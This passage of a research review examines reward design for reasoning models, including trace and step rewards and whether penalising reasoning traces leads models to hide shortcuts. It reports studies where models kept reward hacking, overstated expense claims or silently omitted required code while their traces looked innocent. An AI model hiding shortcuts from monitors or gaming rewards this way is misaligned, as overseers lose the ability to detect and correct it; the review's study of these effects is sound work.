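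GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain why a small weight was enough. As before, the weight cancels out in groups where every answer is correct, and it matters only in mixed ones. Zhu and colleagues sampled six responses per prompt. Suppose two are wrong, two are correct with mismatched traces, and two are correct with matching traces:

| Response | Advantage, $\lambda=0.2$ | Advantage, $\lambda=0.8$ |
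|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | −1.39 | −0.93 |
| Correct answer, mismatched trace | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| Correct answer, matching trace | 0.93 | 1.39 |

At 0.2, training still reinforces a correct answer with a mismatched trace, but only half as strongly as one with a matching trace. At 0.8, training discourages a correct answer with a mismatched trace.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the test also counts a response as correct only if its trace matches the reference. Zhu and colleagues took this strict criterion from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2026). An answer-only reward gives the model no reason to keep its traces in the reference form, so the model might find the missing event as often as before and still be marked wrong for skipping a state. This is especially likely on abductive tasks,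 because their traces must give the state before and after every event. Zhu and colleagues compare the weights only on the strict measure, so the comparison can't show whether the trace term led to more correct answers.

Scores from much larger models also suggest that the strict measure partly tests form. With three worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 26.5% on the abductive tasks, barely above the 23.5% that the 107-million-parameter model scored after reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that existing models are poor at reasoning backward. GPT-5.4's low score may also be partly because three examples don't teach a model to write every state exactly as the reference does.

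The comparison of weights is also only partly a test of unfamiliar difficulty, because its two training mixtures covered 36 and 52 of the 60 combinations. Zhu and colleagues looked separately at combinations missing from training, with $\lambda$ at 0.8, and measured how often at least one of 128 attempts succeeded. On the abductive tasks, the trained model did significantly worse than the pretrained model for six of the ten training mixtures and significantly better for none.

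The score fell most, by 17.9 points, with the mixture that skipped the easy stories used in pretraining. That looks like forgetting, and is weak evidence about harder problems. The other mixture in the weight comparison left out stories that were both deep and crowded, and the score on those fell by only 0.2 points, within the margin of error. So even a heavily weighted trace term didn't extend backward reasoning to harder stories. On the other three kinds of task, the gains outside the training range were about 50% to 70% of those inside it. There is no answer-only model to compare on the same missing combinations, so it's unclear how much the trace term contributed to those gains.

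### When the scorer knows the right steps

The reward in the story experiment depends on a reference for every step. School word problems can supply one too, because some collections include worked solutions. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Their step reward is the share of the model's steps that match a calculation in the reference solution, less a penalty if the trace has more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference. They combined it with the answer reward in different proportions:

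| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

Rewarding only the steps beat rewarding only the answer by ten points. The answer may still matter, since the last calculation in a worked solution usually produces it. The step reward also gives partial credit when all five responses to a prompt are wrong, which is useful for such a weak model.

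However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the gain doesn't show that step rewards help on unfamiliar ones. Palandye and colleagues sorted the test problems by the number of steps in the reference solution but report accuracy only for the whole set. They also trained each model only once. They attribute the dip at a weight of 0.1 to a conflict between the two rewards, but an unlucky run would explain it equally well. If chance can change a score by four or five points, it could also account for part of the ten-point gap.

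Palandye and colleagues checked traces on a sample of 45 problems, counting a trace as valid if it had no contradictions or unsupported jumps. Training only on steps produced fewer valid traces than training only on answers (22% versus 40%), although the paper's summary gives the opposite order. The best result, 60%, came from the model with a weight of 0.9 on steps. The model trained only on steps wrote the longest traces and often contradicted itself. Each matching calculation raised its reward, whether or not the calculations formed a coherent argument.

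For programming problems, a correct program can supply the reference. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, as everyday stories that don't mention code. They inserted probes into a correct program for each problem, so that running it produced a list of intermediate values. Their trace reward is based on the share of these values that the model's reasoning reaches.

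They compared this reward with an answer-only reward and two process reward models. One of these learned from PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. The other, Math-Shepherd, learned from labels that software generated. All the runs used GRPO on Qwen3-8B. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Reward | Rewritten contest problems | Five general tests | Four mathematics tests | Three programming tests |
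|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| Answer only | 52.2 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| Program checkpoints | 54.5 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 47.5 |
| PRM800K | 43.8 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 45.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 43.9 | 65.7 | 65.3 | 46.0 |

Adding checkpoints to the answer reward raised scores by 1.2 points on general tests, excluding the rewritten contest problems, and by 1.1 points in mathematics, but lowered them by half a point in programming. Zhang and colleagues emphasize larger gains, of 5.0 points in general reasoning and 3.8 in mathematics, but they measure these against the untrained model and count the rewritten contest problems as a general test.

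Nearly all of the general gain comes from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 44.4% on it before training, 42.6% after answer-only training and 48.5% after training with checkpoints. On the other four general tests, the differences between the answer-only and checkpoint models almost cancel out. The GPQA results are what would be expected if answer-only training overfitted and the checkpoints prevented it, but one test out of five is weak evidence, especially as the training contained nothing resembling graduate-level science.

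Both process reward models did worse than the plain answer reward in every column. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' narrow training on mathematical derivations, which left them unable to score reasoning about stories and algorithms. A learned scorer can therefore be unreliable on tasks unlike those it was trained on, while a program's intermediate values stay correct whatever the story is about.

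The choice of training problems mattered more than the choice of reward. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the original Codeforces problems with an answer-only reward, its average on the five general tests fell to 60.9%, below its starting point. Training on the rewritten stories with the same kind of reward raised it to 66.2%. This 5.3-point difference is more than four times the gain from the checkpoints. In a preliminary study, a Qwen3 model tried to write code for 38.7% of the original problems but only 0.7% of the stories. The researchers believe the familiar contest format prompts the model to recall memorized programs instead of reasoning about the specific case.

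### When the scorer sees only the shape of the argument

Most tasks have no reference for each step. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, tried to do without one by scoring how a trace is built. Their method draws on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which data support a claim by way of a warrant, the reason that connects them. A small language model labels each sentence of the trace with one or more of eight roles. Besides claims, data and warrants, these include qualifiers (such as "perhaps") and monitoring, in which the writer checks progress. A program then computes

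$$\text{TRACE}=0.7\,V+0.3\,C,\qquad C=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N_{\text{good}}-N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{total}}}+1\right)$$

$V$ measures how closely the roles in each sentence match an approved combination. A plain claim scores 1 and a hedged claim 0.5. $C$ counts the transitions between neighboring sentences, treating a move from a warrant to a claim as good and a move from one expression of doubt to another as bad. The score does not depend on whether any sentence is true, so in the twelve-pen problem, a confident argument that ends in 24 can score as well as one that ends in 8.

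Kim and Yang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. They tested it on new problems from GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren:

| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Answer and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
| Answer, length and TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

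On ARC-Challenge, the TRACE reward raised accuracy by two percentage points, or about 23 of the 1,172 questions, which could be due to chance. The reward it was compared with also includes a bonus for longer traces, so the comparison isn't strictly with answer-only training.

Kim and Yang had also used ARC-Challenge to tune their score, so it was less unfamiliar than a completely new benchmark, even though the model hadn't trained on it. To decide which transitions were good and which were bad, they tried many possible sets and kept the one whose scores best matched models' accuracy on 39 benchmarks, including GSM8K and ARC-Challenge.

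The structure score was of little use without the answer reward. When Kim and Yang rewarded only structure, the trace shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence and no hedging. When they added the length bonus, the model wrote well-structured arguments that had nothing to do with the facts. The answer reward stopped both kinds of reward hacking, at least on these tasks.

Gwak and Ritter score how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over the response, which is even further from the content. In their experiment, agreement with the majority of the model's own answers replaced the checker. The table compares results on the 30 AIME 2026 problems used for training with the average over three unfamiliar tests: HMMT (another mathematics competition), MinervaMath, and the hardest part of GPQA.

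| Model and reward | AIME 2026 | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| 1.7B, majority answer only | 30.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.7B, random trace scores added | 32.7% | 23.8% |
| 1.7B, uncertainty scores added | 35.3% | 25.0% |
| 4B, before training | 55.3% | 33.0% |
| 4B, majority answer only | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| 4B, uncertainty scores added | 55.3% | 34.3% |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, the uncertainty scores appear to have prevented slight overfitting. Rewarding only the majority answer improved the model on the problems it trained on but slightly lowered its average on unfamiliar tests. Training with the uncertainty scores brought no gain on the training problems but improved the model on all three unfamiliar tests. About two-thirds of its advantage over majority-only training came from solving about one extra problem on HMMT, which has only a few dozen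 problems. For the smaller model, the advantage on unfamiliar tests was 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 2.85.

Gwak and Ritter also tested whether the smaller model could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on CriticBench, which it had not trained for. Adding the uncertainty scores raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 68.0%, and this time the interval excluded zero. But the random trace scores also produced 68.0%. The benefit evidently came from giving different rewards to responses with the same answer, regardless of what the scores measured.

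On another training set, S1K, the content of the scores seemed to matter more. Average accuracy on the same four mathematics and science tests was 28.6% with the majority answer alone, 28.4% with random scores, 29.6% with the uncertainty scores, and 30.3% with a score for the model's confidence. On AIME problems, the uncertainty scores had done slightly better than the confidence score.

These scores probably do not work by selecting better reasoning. Gwak and Ritter had an AI judge compare traces that ended in the same correct answer. The judge rated traces chosen by the confidence score above randomly chosen ones. For the smaller model, it rated traces chosen by the uncertainty score below random ones, even though that score helped more in several training experiments. The clearest gain from the uncertainty score came in supervised training, without reinforcement learning. Using the score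 to weight correct solutions gave an average accuracy of 29.5% on the four tests, compared with 27.6% when every correct solution had equal weight (the interval for the difference is 0.4 to 3.4 points). But the training problems came from earlier years of AIME, so one of the four tests, AIME 2026, was of a familiar kind. The average gain on the other three was only 1.0 point.

### Is the gain larger on unfamiliar tasks?

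Better scores on an unfamiliar test don't by themselves show that a trace term prevents overfitting. The term may simply help the model learn more from the same data, with part of the improvement carrying over. If its main effect were to prevent overfitting, the gain should be larger on unfamiliar tasks. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, over the same training without the trace term:

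| Comparison | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Yang, 1.5B | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B, general tests | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Gwak and Ritter, 1.7B | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Gwak and Ritter, 4B | −4.7 | 1.5 |

Only the last row has the expected pattern. The first three rows fit better with the idea that the models had learned the training task more thoroughly, though this comparison is rough because points on different tests aren't equivalent.

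The earlier experiment with altered rules of arithmetic produced a very different result, with step rewards adding 1.9 points on the original MATH problems and 29.8 on the altered ones. The tests probably explain the difference. The altered problems were designed so that a model relying on one particular habit would fail. ARC-Challenge and GPQA differ from the training problems in many ways, and a model can do badly on them because it lacks the required knowledge. A general benchmark may therefore miss a shortcut that a purpose-built test would expose.

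The number of training runs is a serious limitation. Zhu and colleagues trained once per mixture and warn against reading much into gaps of a few points. Their confidence intervals, like those of Gwak and Ritter, account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, which can be large. In the ACOER experiments on length rewards, two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions ended almost 25 points apart.

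Model size also limits the conclusions. The largest model in these comparisons has 8 billion parameters, and the one in the most controlled experiment has 107 million. A weak model that rarely completes a solution has much to gain from credit for individual steps. A stronger one may already reason step by step after answer-only training, as the larger model did on the causal reasoning problems. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of their model with up to 1 billion parameters, and abductive tasks remained the weakest of the four kinds, at 33.5%. They didn't repeat the comparison of trace weights at those sizes, so it is unknown whether the damage from answer-only training shrinks as models grow.

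### Misleading captions

Some tests are unfamiliar because they contain false information. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They asked simple questions about counting and position, such as which side of an object faces the camera. In some tests, they put a caption with a wrong answer before the question. In others, they started the model's reasoning with a false statement and let it continue.

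They call a response faithful if its final answer agrees with the conclusion of its reasoning trace, as judged by another language model. Unlike Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance, this doesn't test whether the answer depended on the trace. Even so, as reinforcement learning made the models more accurate on the standard benchmarks, their answers agreed less and less with their traces.

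Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on examples with misleading text made the models harder to mislead, but their reasoning traces still diverged from their answers. Adding a reward for faithfulness restored the match between traces and answers. Combining the remedies made training unstable, and it could collapse onto shortcut strategies, with little improvement in robustness.

The collapse is less surprising given that the faithfulness reward only requires the trace and answer to agree. Suppose an image shows the left side of a car and the caption says it is the right side. A model that repeats the caption in both its trace and its answer earns the reward despite being wrong. It would not earn the reward if it repeated the caption in its trace but answered correctly from the image. Zhao and colleagues found this inconsistency often in existing open models, and the models that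 best resisted misleading text were also the most inconsistent. Rewarding agreement can lead such a model to correct its trace, but it can also lead it to follow the caption in both places. The answer reward should discourage following the caption, but only in examples where the caption is wrong.

The models also had little need for their reasoning traces on these tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested five reasoning models built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without a prompt that suppressed the reasoning. Suppressing it changed accuracy by less than 2.3 points in 23 of 25 comparisons and raised accuracy by more than 5 points in the other two. If a model can answer from the image alone, it can add whatever explanation earns the faithfulness reward.

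Closed commercial models made the same kinds of mistakes in these tests, but they resisted the misleading text better, often identifying the caption as wrong, and their reasoning traces agreed with their answers more often. Zhao and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to current open training methods rather than to the tasks themselves.

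## Do penalties on reasoning teach models to hide it?

Developers read reasoning traces partly to catch bad behavior. If a coding model writes that it will make the tests pass without solving the problem, a person or a second model can notice and reject the code. Researchers call a trace monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect such behavior from it.

If the reward includes the detector and penalizes the model whenever its trace mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This partly happened in a training run at Google. Traces can also stop reflecting a model's behavior when nobody scores them, so leaving them out of the reward doesn't guarantee honest or readable reasoning.

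### How the words can change while the behavior stays

Suppose a shortcut passes the tests on 90% of a set of programming tasks, and honest work passes on 60%. The reward drops by 0.5 if the trace mentions the shortcut. These invented figures give the following average rewards:

| Response | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned in the trace | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.9 | 0.9 |
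| Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The penalty gives a successful honest attempt a higher reward than an open shortcut. That would be enough if the model never sampled a silent shortcut. But suppose a GRPO group contains five open shortcuts, one silent shortcut and two honest attempts, and all pass except one honest attempt. The open shortcuts get an advantage of −0.21 and the failed honest attempt gets −1.88. The silent shortcut and the successful honest attempt both get +1.46, because both pass and neither is penalized.

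A model can learn to hide its reasoning this way without intending to deceive anyone, but only if it can take the shortcut without writing about it first. If the shortcut needs a written plan, a penalty that removes the plan should remove the shortcut too.

In one informal experiment, a model filed expense claims and was rewarded more for larger ones, but penalized for planning in its reasoning trace to overstate them. It kept overstating them while producing innocent-looking traces, and continued even when the experimenter deleted the traces. The model didn't need a written plan, so the traces weren't hiding one. The experimenter had not managed to build a case in which the behavior required written planning and persisted despite the penalty.

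Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that too much training pressure against reasoning traces that revealed reward hacking made a much stronger model's hacking harder to detect but did not stop it.

### Google's accidental experiment

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty meant for shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

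If the measures all count the same hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the reasoning didn't reveal rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did reveal fell from about 89 to 80. That is a drop of about 10%, compared with 61% for telltale words. Many traces must therefore have used fewer of these words while still revealing the hack, or the model must have stopped discussing hacks that it considered but didn't carry out. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought that hacking was falling fast.

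In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, since ordinary training can also make high-scoring shortcuts more common. The model already took some shortcuts silently before the pressure began, which training could then reinforce.

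*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Accidental pressure doesn't always have such visible effects. OpenAI also found that it had graded some models' traces by mistake during reinforcement learning. Its 2026 report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, describes no clear loss of monitorability, though OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage and aims to avoid it. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer for Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry that the incidents would otherwise have caused. The two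 companies' results are compatible if the pressure was weaker or rarer in OpenAI's runs.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents can mislead people about current models, for instance by making intentional misbehavior look like a mistake. A later model that learns from the affected traces could also inherit the problem. According to the article, the accidents undermine Anthropic's risk report only to a limited extent, because the report didn't rely much on reading traces.

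### Pressure that reaches the trace indirectly

Training can still affect the trace when graders see only the output. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which penalizing a property of the output also suppressed that property in the trace, even when it mattered for completing the task. One explanation is that the model conditions its answer on the trace. A harmless-looking trace makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

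Developers can also push models toward hiding their reasoning without penalizing it in the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that developers may use traces to find loopholes in their training tasks and then close them. This removes the loopholes that models discuss openly but leaves the others in place for the next run. Although each repair is sensible, over many runs this could favor shortcuts that leave little sign in the trace.

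### Leftover reasoning

A reasoning trace can become uninformative simply because the model no longer relies on it to reach the answer. A reward based only on the answer reinforces everything in a successful response, including text that didn't contribute to the success. A phrasing that happens to appear with good answers can therefore become common early in training and persist after the model has learned to produce those answers without it. Some researchers call the result vestigial reasoning.

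The main example is a task in which a model approves or rejects loan applications and earns reward for following a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. After training, experimenters made the model answer without a reasoning trace. Its decisions were similar and only slightly less accurate, so it hardly needed the trace, even though the trace had looked like the basis for its decisions.

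The same task shows that training can reinforce leaving a factor out of the trace, even without a penalty on the trace. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve applicants whose net income is negative. A model that mentions income will usually reason in the ordinary way, favor applicants with a high income, and lose the reward. Traces that never mention income are more often followed by a rewarded decision, so training reinforces them, even as the model learns to base its decisions on income. When the rule was the sensible one, approving applicants with a positive income, mentioning income was correlated with reward.

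Once the model answers equally well whatever reasoning it writes, the reward for correct answers neither preserves the old wording nor removes it. This may have happened on some of the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found that the reasoning had almost no causal importance for the answer.

Critics of this argument expect a length penalty to remove most of the leftover text. On the loan task, it might remove the whole trace, and a reader would then lose even an unreliable record of what the model used to consider. Some researchers would rather let models ramble, so that training never rewards careful choice of words, while others prefer short traces because long ones leave more room for hidden content.

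Text that looks strange or useless can still help a model perform well. Jose (2025) found that leading models sometimes wrote passages that people couldn't read, and that removing those passages considerably lowered performance.

### Drift when only the answer counts

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, try to prove that answer-only training lets a model's language move arbitrarily far from human language. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

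$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\left(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $P$ is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for the prompt $x$. Nobody can compute $P$, but the proofs need only that it exists and gives every possible text some probability, however small.

The first theorem shows that drift has no upper limit in sequences of models where the expected answer reward never falls. For example, the starting model can be mixed with a growing proportion of a model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. As that proportion grows, the reward never falls and drift increases without limit. A second theorem shows that drift has a finite limit in supervised training, because the model must stay at least as close to a fixed distribution of example traces as it was at the start.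 That limit may be very high, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run could drift further than a particular reinforcement-learning run.

This supports the conclusion that the answer reward does nothing to counter drift, but it doesn't show that training will cause any. Sullivan and Koller themselves cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, and their definition of a training run leaves out the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close.

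The third theorem is more striking. For every limit $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser limit $\delta$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\mathcal{R}(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\text{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}\mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected answer reward. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, which this model never does, so its drift is infinite. If we mix a little of this model into the best model within the limit $\epsilon$, the mixture has a higher reward. The mixture must therefore lie outside the limit, or the model we started with wouldn't have been the best one inside.

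Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep traces readable during this training without giving up performance. The proof doesn't go that far, because it counts any departure from what people write as drift, including being right more often. Suppose people answer the twelve-pen problem correctly 90% of the time. A model writes exactly the traces that people write for each answer, but gives the right answer more often:

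| Probability of answering 8 | Drift |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 |
| 0.999999 | 1.06 |

Drift rises without bound as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even though a person might have written any of its traces. Capping drift can also have very little effect on accuracy, and in this example a cap of 0.60 loses at most one correct answer in 10,000.

Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, and that they haven't established how steeply the achievable reward rises with drift. In reply, they consider a problem that most people get wrong. If a model's traces stay like those of most people but its answers become correct, they argue, then wrong reasoning now precedes right answers, so the words must have changed meaning. This could happen, but the model could instead write the sound solution that only a few people would write.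 That would raise drift by their definition while making the trace more useful to a reader. Their reply is strongest for problems that almost nobody can solve, but even then a new solution can be written in plain language.

### Can another model follow the trace?

Their experiments measure readability more directly. They trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using either reinforcement learning (a variant of GRPO with answer rewards) or supervised training on worked solutions, with five runs for each model and method. They then cut each trace at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. The last column of the table compares versions of similar accuracy from the two methods. It gives the area under the curve of the difference in correct guesses, and a negative number means that the traces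 from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before | After answer rewards | After supervised training | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 |

Qwen, which showed almost no drift, could already solve many of the problems before training. It often gave the right answer and then went on to generate new problems, so the checker read a later answer instead. Counting those first answers, Qwen solved about 61% of the problems, and much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Sullivan and Koller take this as support for their hypothesis that drift comes with learning something new, as Llama and Gemma had to.

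Three models are too few to settle that. The readability scores also compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, not with the same model before training, so they don't show how much the answer rewards reduced readability. The supervised models had learned to write like tidy worked solutions, which probably made their answers easier to guess. In the paper's example of drift, a trained model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which looks at least as much like an ordinary mistake as a new use of words.

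Sullivan and Koller also found that Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement-learning runs were worse at following each other's traces than models from different supervised runs. If each run drifts in its own direction, training on the same problems doesn't guarantee that one model can monitor another's traces. But the models were very small, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested the third theorem, which is about what is lost by limiting drift.

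The word "drift" also covers switching to another language, even when the text is still readable to people who know that language. Rewards for keeping to one language can make a trace easier to read, but they don't make the model mention its shortcuts.

### Shorter traces that mention more

A length penalty doesn't target admissions, but it could still encourage a model to leave things out. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect traces to become less informative. One informal study found something different. Two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics with the gated reward

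$$R=r_{\text{answer}}\left[1-\alpha\,s(z)\right]$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response to the same prompt, and $s$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.4, a correct response of average length earns 0.8, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.71.

They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a hint that pointed to one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they called its trace faithful if the trace gave the hint as a reason. The more the penalty had shortened a model's mathematics responses, the more often its traces on this test were faithful. Shorter traces were already more faithful before the penalty, but this explained only about 41% of the increase in the most heavily penalized Qwen model. That model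 was also more likely than the unpenalized model to acknowledge the hint when asked about it afterwards, even when both were given the same trace.

The result depends on what counts as faithful. Earlier work reported that length penalties made traces less faithful, but it tested for this by searching the traces for words from the hint. A trace that includes the professor's opinion and a statement that the model will reason independently would pass that test, even if the model then copied the professor's answer. The two researchers largely reproduced the earlier result when they used the older measure.

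They couldn't explain the increase, but there are two likely reasons the penalty did little harm. First, a model can mention a hint in about 20 words. If the standard deviation of length is 1,000 tokens, an extra 20 tokens lower the reward by about 0.002, and this difference stayed small because the training didn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Second, the mathematics problems contained no hints, so the training never penalized the model for admitting it had used one.

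However, the trained model took more shortcuts. Before training, when asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text with one mistake, the Qwen model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. On two programming tasks, a more heavily penalized version often left out parts of a file that it had been told to return in full, and its trace gave no sign of this. The omitted parts needed no changes, and performance recovered when the researchers rearranged the code so that later parts did need editing. The penalty on length therefore made the model more open about using hints, but also led to shortcuts that a reader of the trace would miss. Both findings come from small models, and the code example comes from only two tasks.

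### Penalizing admissions and rewarding sound steps

A reward term applied to a model's reasoning encourages the model to hide a behavior if, between two responses with that behavior, it gives a higher score to the one that doesn't mention it. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts always favors the response that doesn't mention them. A length penalty favors that response very slightly, and a reward for the right language or layout doesn't favor either.

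Rewarding sound steps could put much the same pressure on a model as penalizing it for admitting what it did, even if the designer never meant to punish honesty. Suppose a model copies the answer to the twelve-pen problem from a hint. If it writes that it took 8 from the hint, a step scorer will probably find no valid derivation and give a low score. If it instead adds a neat argument about four groups of three, the score will be high. The argument is sound and readable, but it hides what the model did. This differs from gaming a quality scorer with empty steps, because here each step can be correct.

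Researchers have tested the effects of penalizing admissions more directly than those of rewarding reasoning quality. The Google run measured both what the model did and whether its trace mentioned it, while the experiments with step scores and rubrics mostly measured accuracy or the quality of the text. Yu and colleagues showed that rewarding sufficiency made traces easier for another model to use, and Zhao and colleagues showed that rewarding agreement made traces and answers consistent again. Neither result shows whether a model would mention a shortcut it had taken.

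A different approach is to reward traces for revealing more about the output. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) investigates whether this can keep a model monitorable even when other parts of the reward push against the monitor. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output, and $Y$ the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The information that the trace gives about the output splits into two parts:

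$$I(Z;O\mid X)=I(Z;Y\mid X)+I(Z;O\mid X,Y)$$

The monitor needs the first part on the right, the information about cheating. The second part is everything else the trace reveals, such as which variable names the program will use. Rewarding the total means nobody has to label cheating in advance, but the total can rise while the first part falls. For example, training could raise the total from 3 bits to 4 while the information about cheating falls from 0.8 bits to 0.3 and the rest rises from 2.2 to 3.7. The paper rules this out by assuming that training only adds information about the output. A penalty on admissions makes that assumption less plausible, because it rewards the model for removing the information the monitor needs.

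## Can other changes to training solve the same problem?

Scoring a reasoning trace takes extra compute, and the model may game the score or learn to leave things out of the trace. If training has stalled because the learning signal has vanished, a developer can often restore the signal without scoring the trace, by changing the training prompts or the number of samples. Other changes can counter sharpening, but less reliably. Shortcuts are harder to remove because, under most of these changes, they still earn as much reward as before.

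### Dropping prompts that give no signal

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO* (Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B, the share of prompts that the model solved in every attempt kept growing, so each batch gave the model less to learn from. Dynamic sampling discards any prompt whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

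The full recipe raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50%. Dynamic sampling, the last of the five changes, brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, though it might have added more or less on its own.

The discarded groups had zero advantage, so dropping them doesn't change the average direction of the update. Each update then contains more useful groups, which makes it less noisy. But filling a batch requires sampling more groups, 2.4 times as many if 59% give no signal, which was about the share in the earlier GRPO run on MATH. The ByteDance team still found that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer updates.

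That approach breaks down when correct answers are rare. If a model solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, only about one group of eight in 125 is usable, so finding one takes about 1,000 responses. Jiang and colleagues call this sample starvation. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) adds that a fixed group size discards most of the nearly solved prompts, so training concentrates on a narrow band of medium difficulty. Its method varies the number of samples per prompt.

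Other tests of filtering have been less favorable. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6% on four mathematics tests with filtering and 71.2% without it. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes a related method that stores and reuses informative prompts. It greatly reduced the number of useless groups and sped up learning, but accuracy eventually levelled off at the same point as in ordinary training. The signal lost to useless groups can apparently slow training without limiting final accuracy.

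*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling. It attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove good responses and leave inferior ones. The original rule can't do that, because it keeps or drops each group of responses as a whole.

Several methods are designed to avoid this waste. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts a prompt's difficulty before the model generates any answers. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that taking more samples per prompt cut the rate of useless groups by 17% when training a very large model. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature based on a prompt's history, so that prompts without a signal can produce mixed results again.

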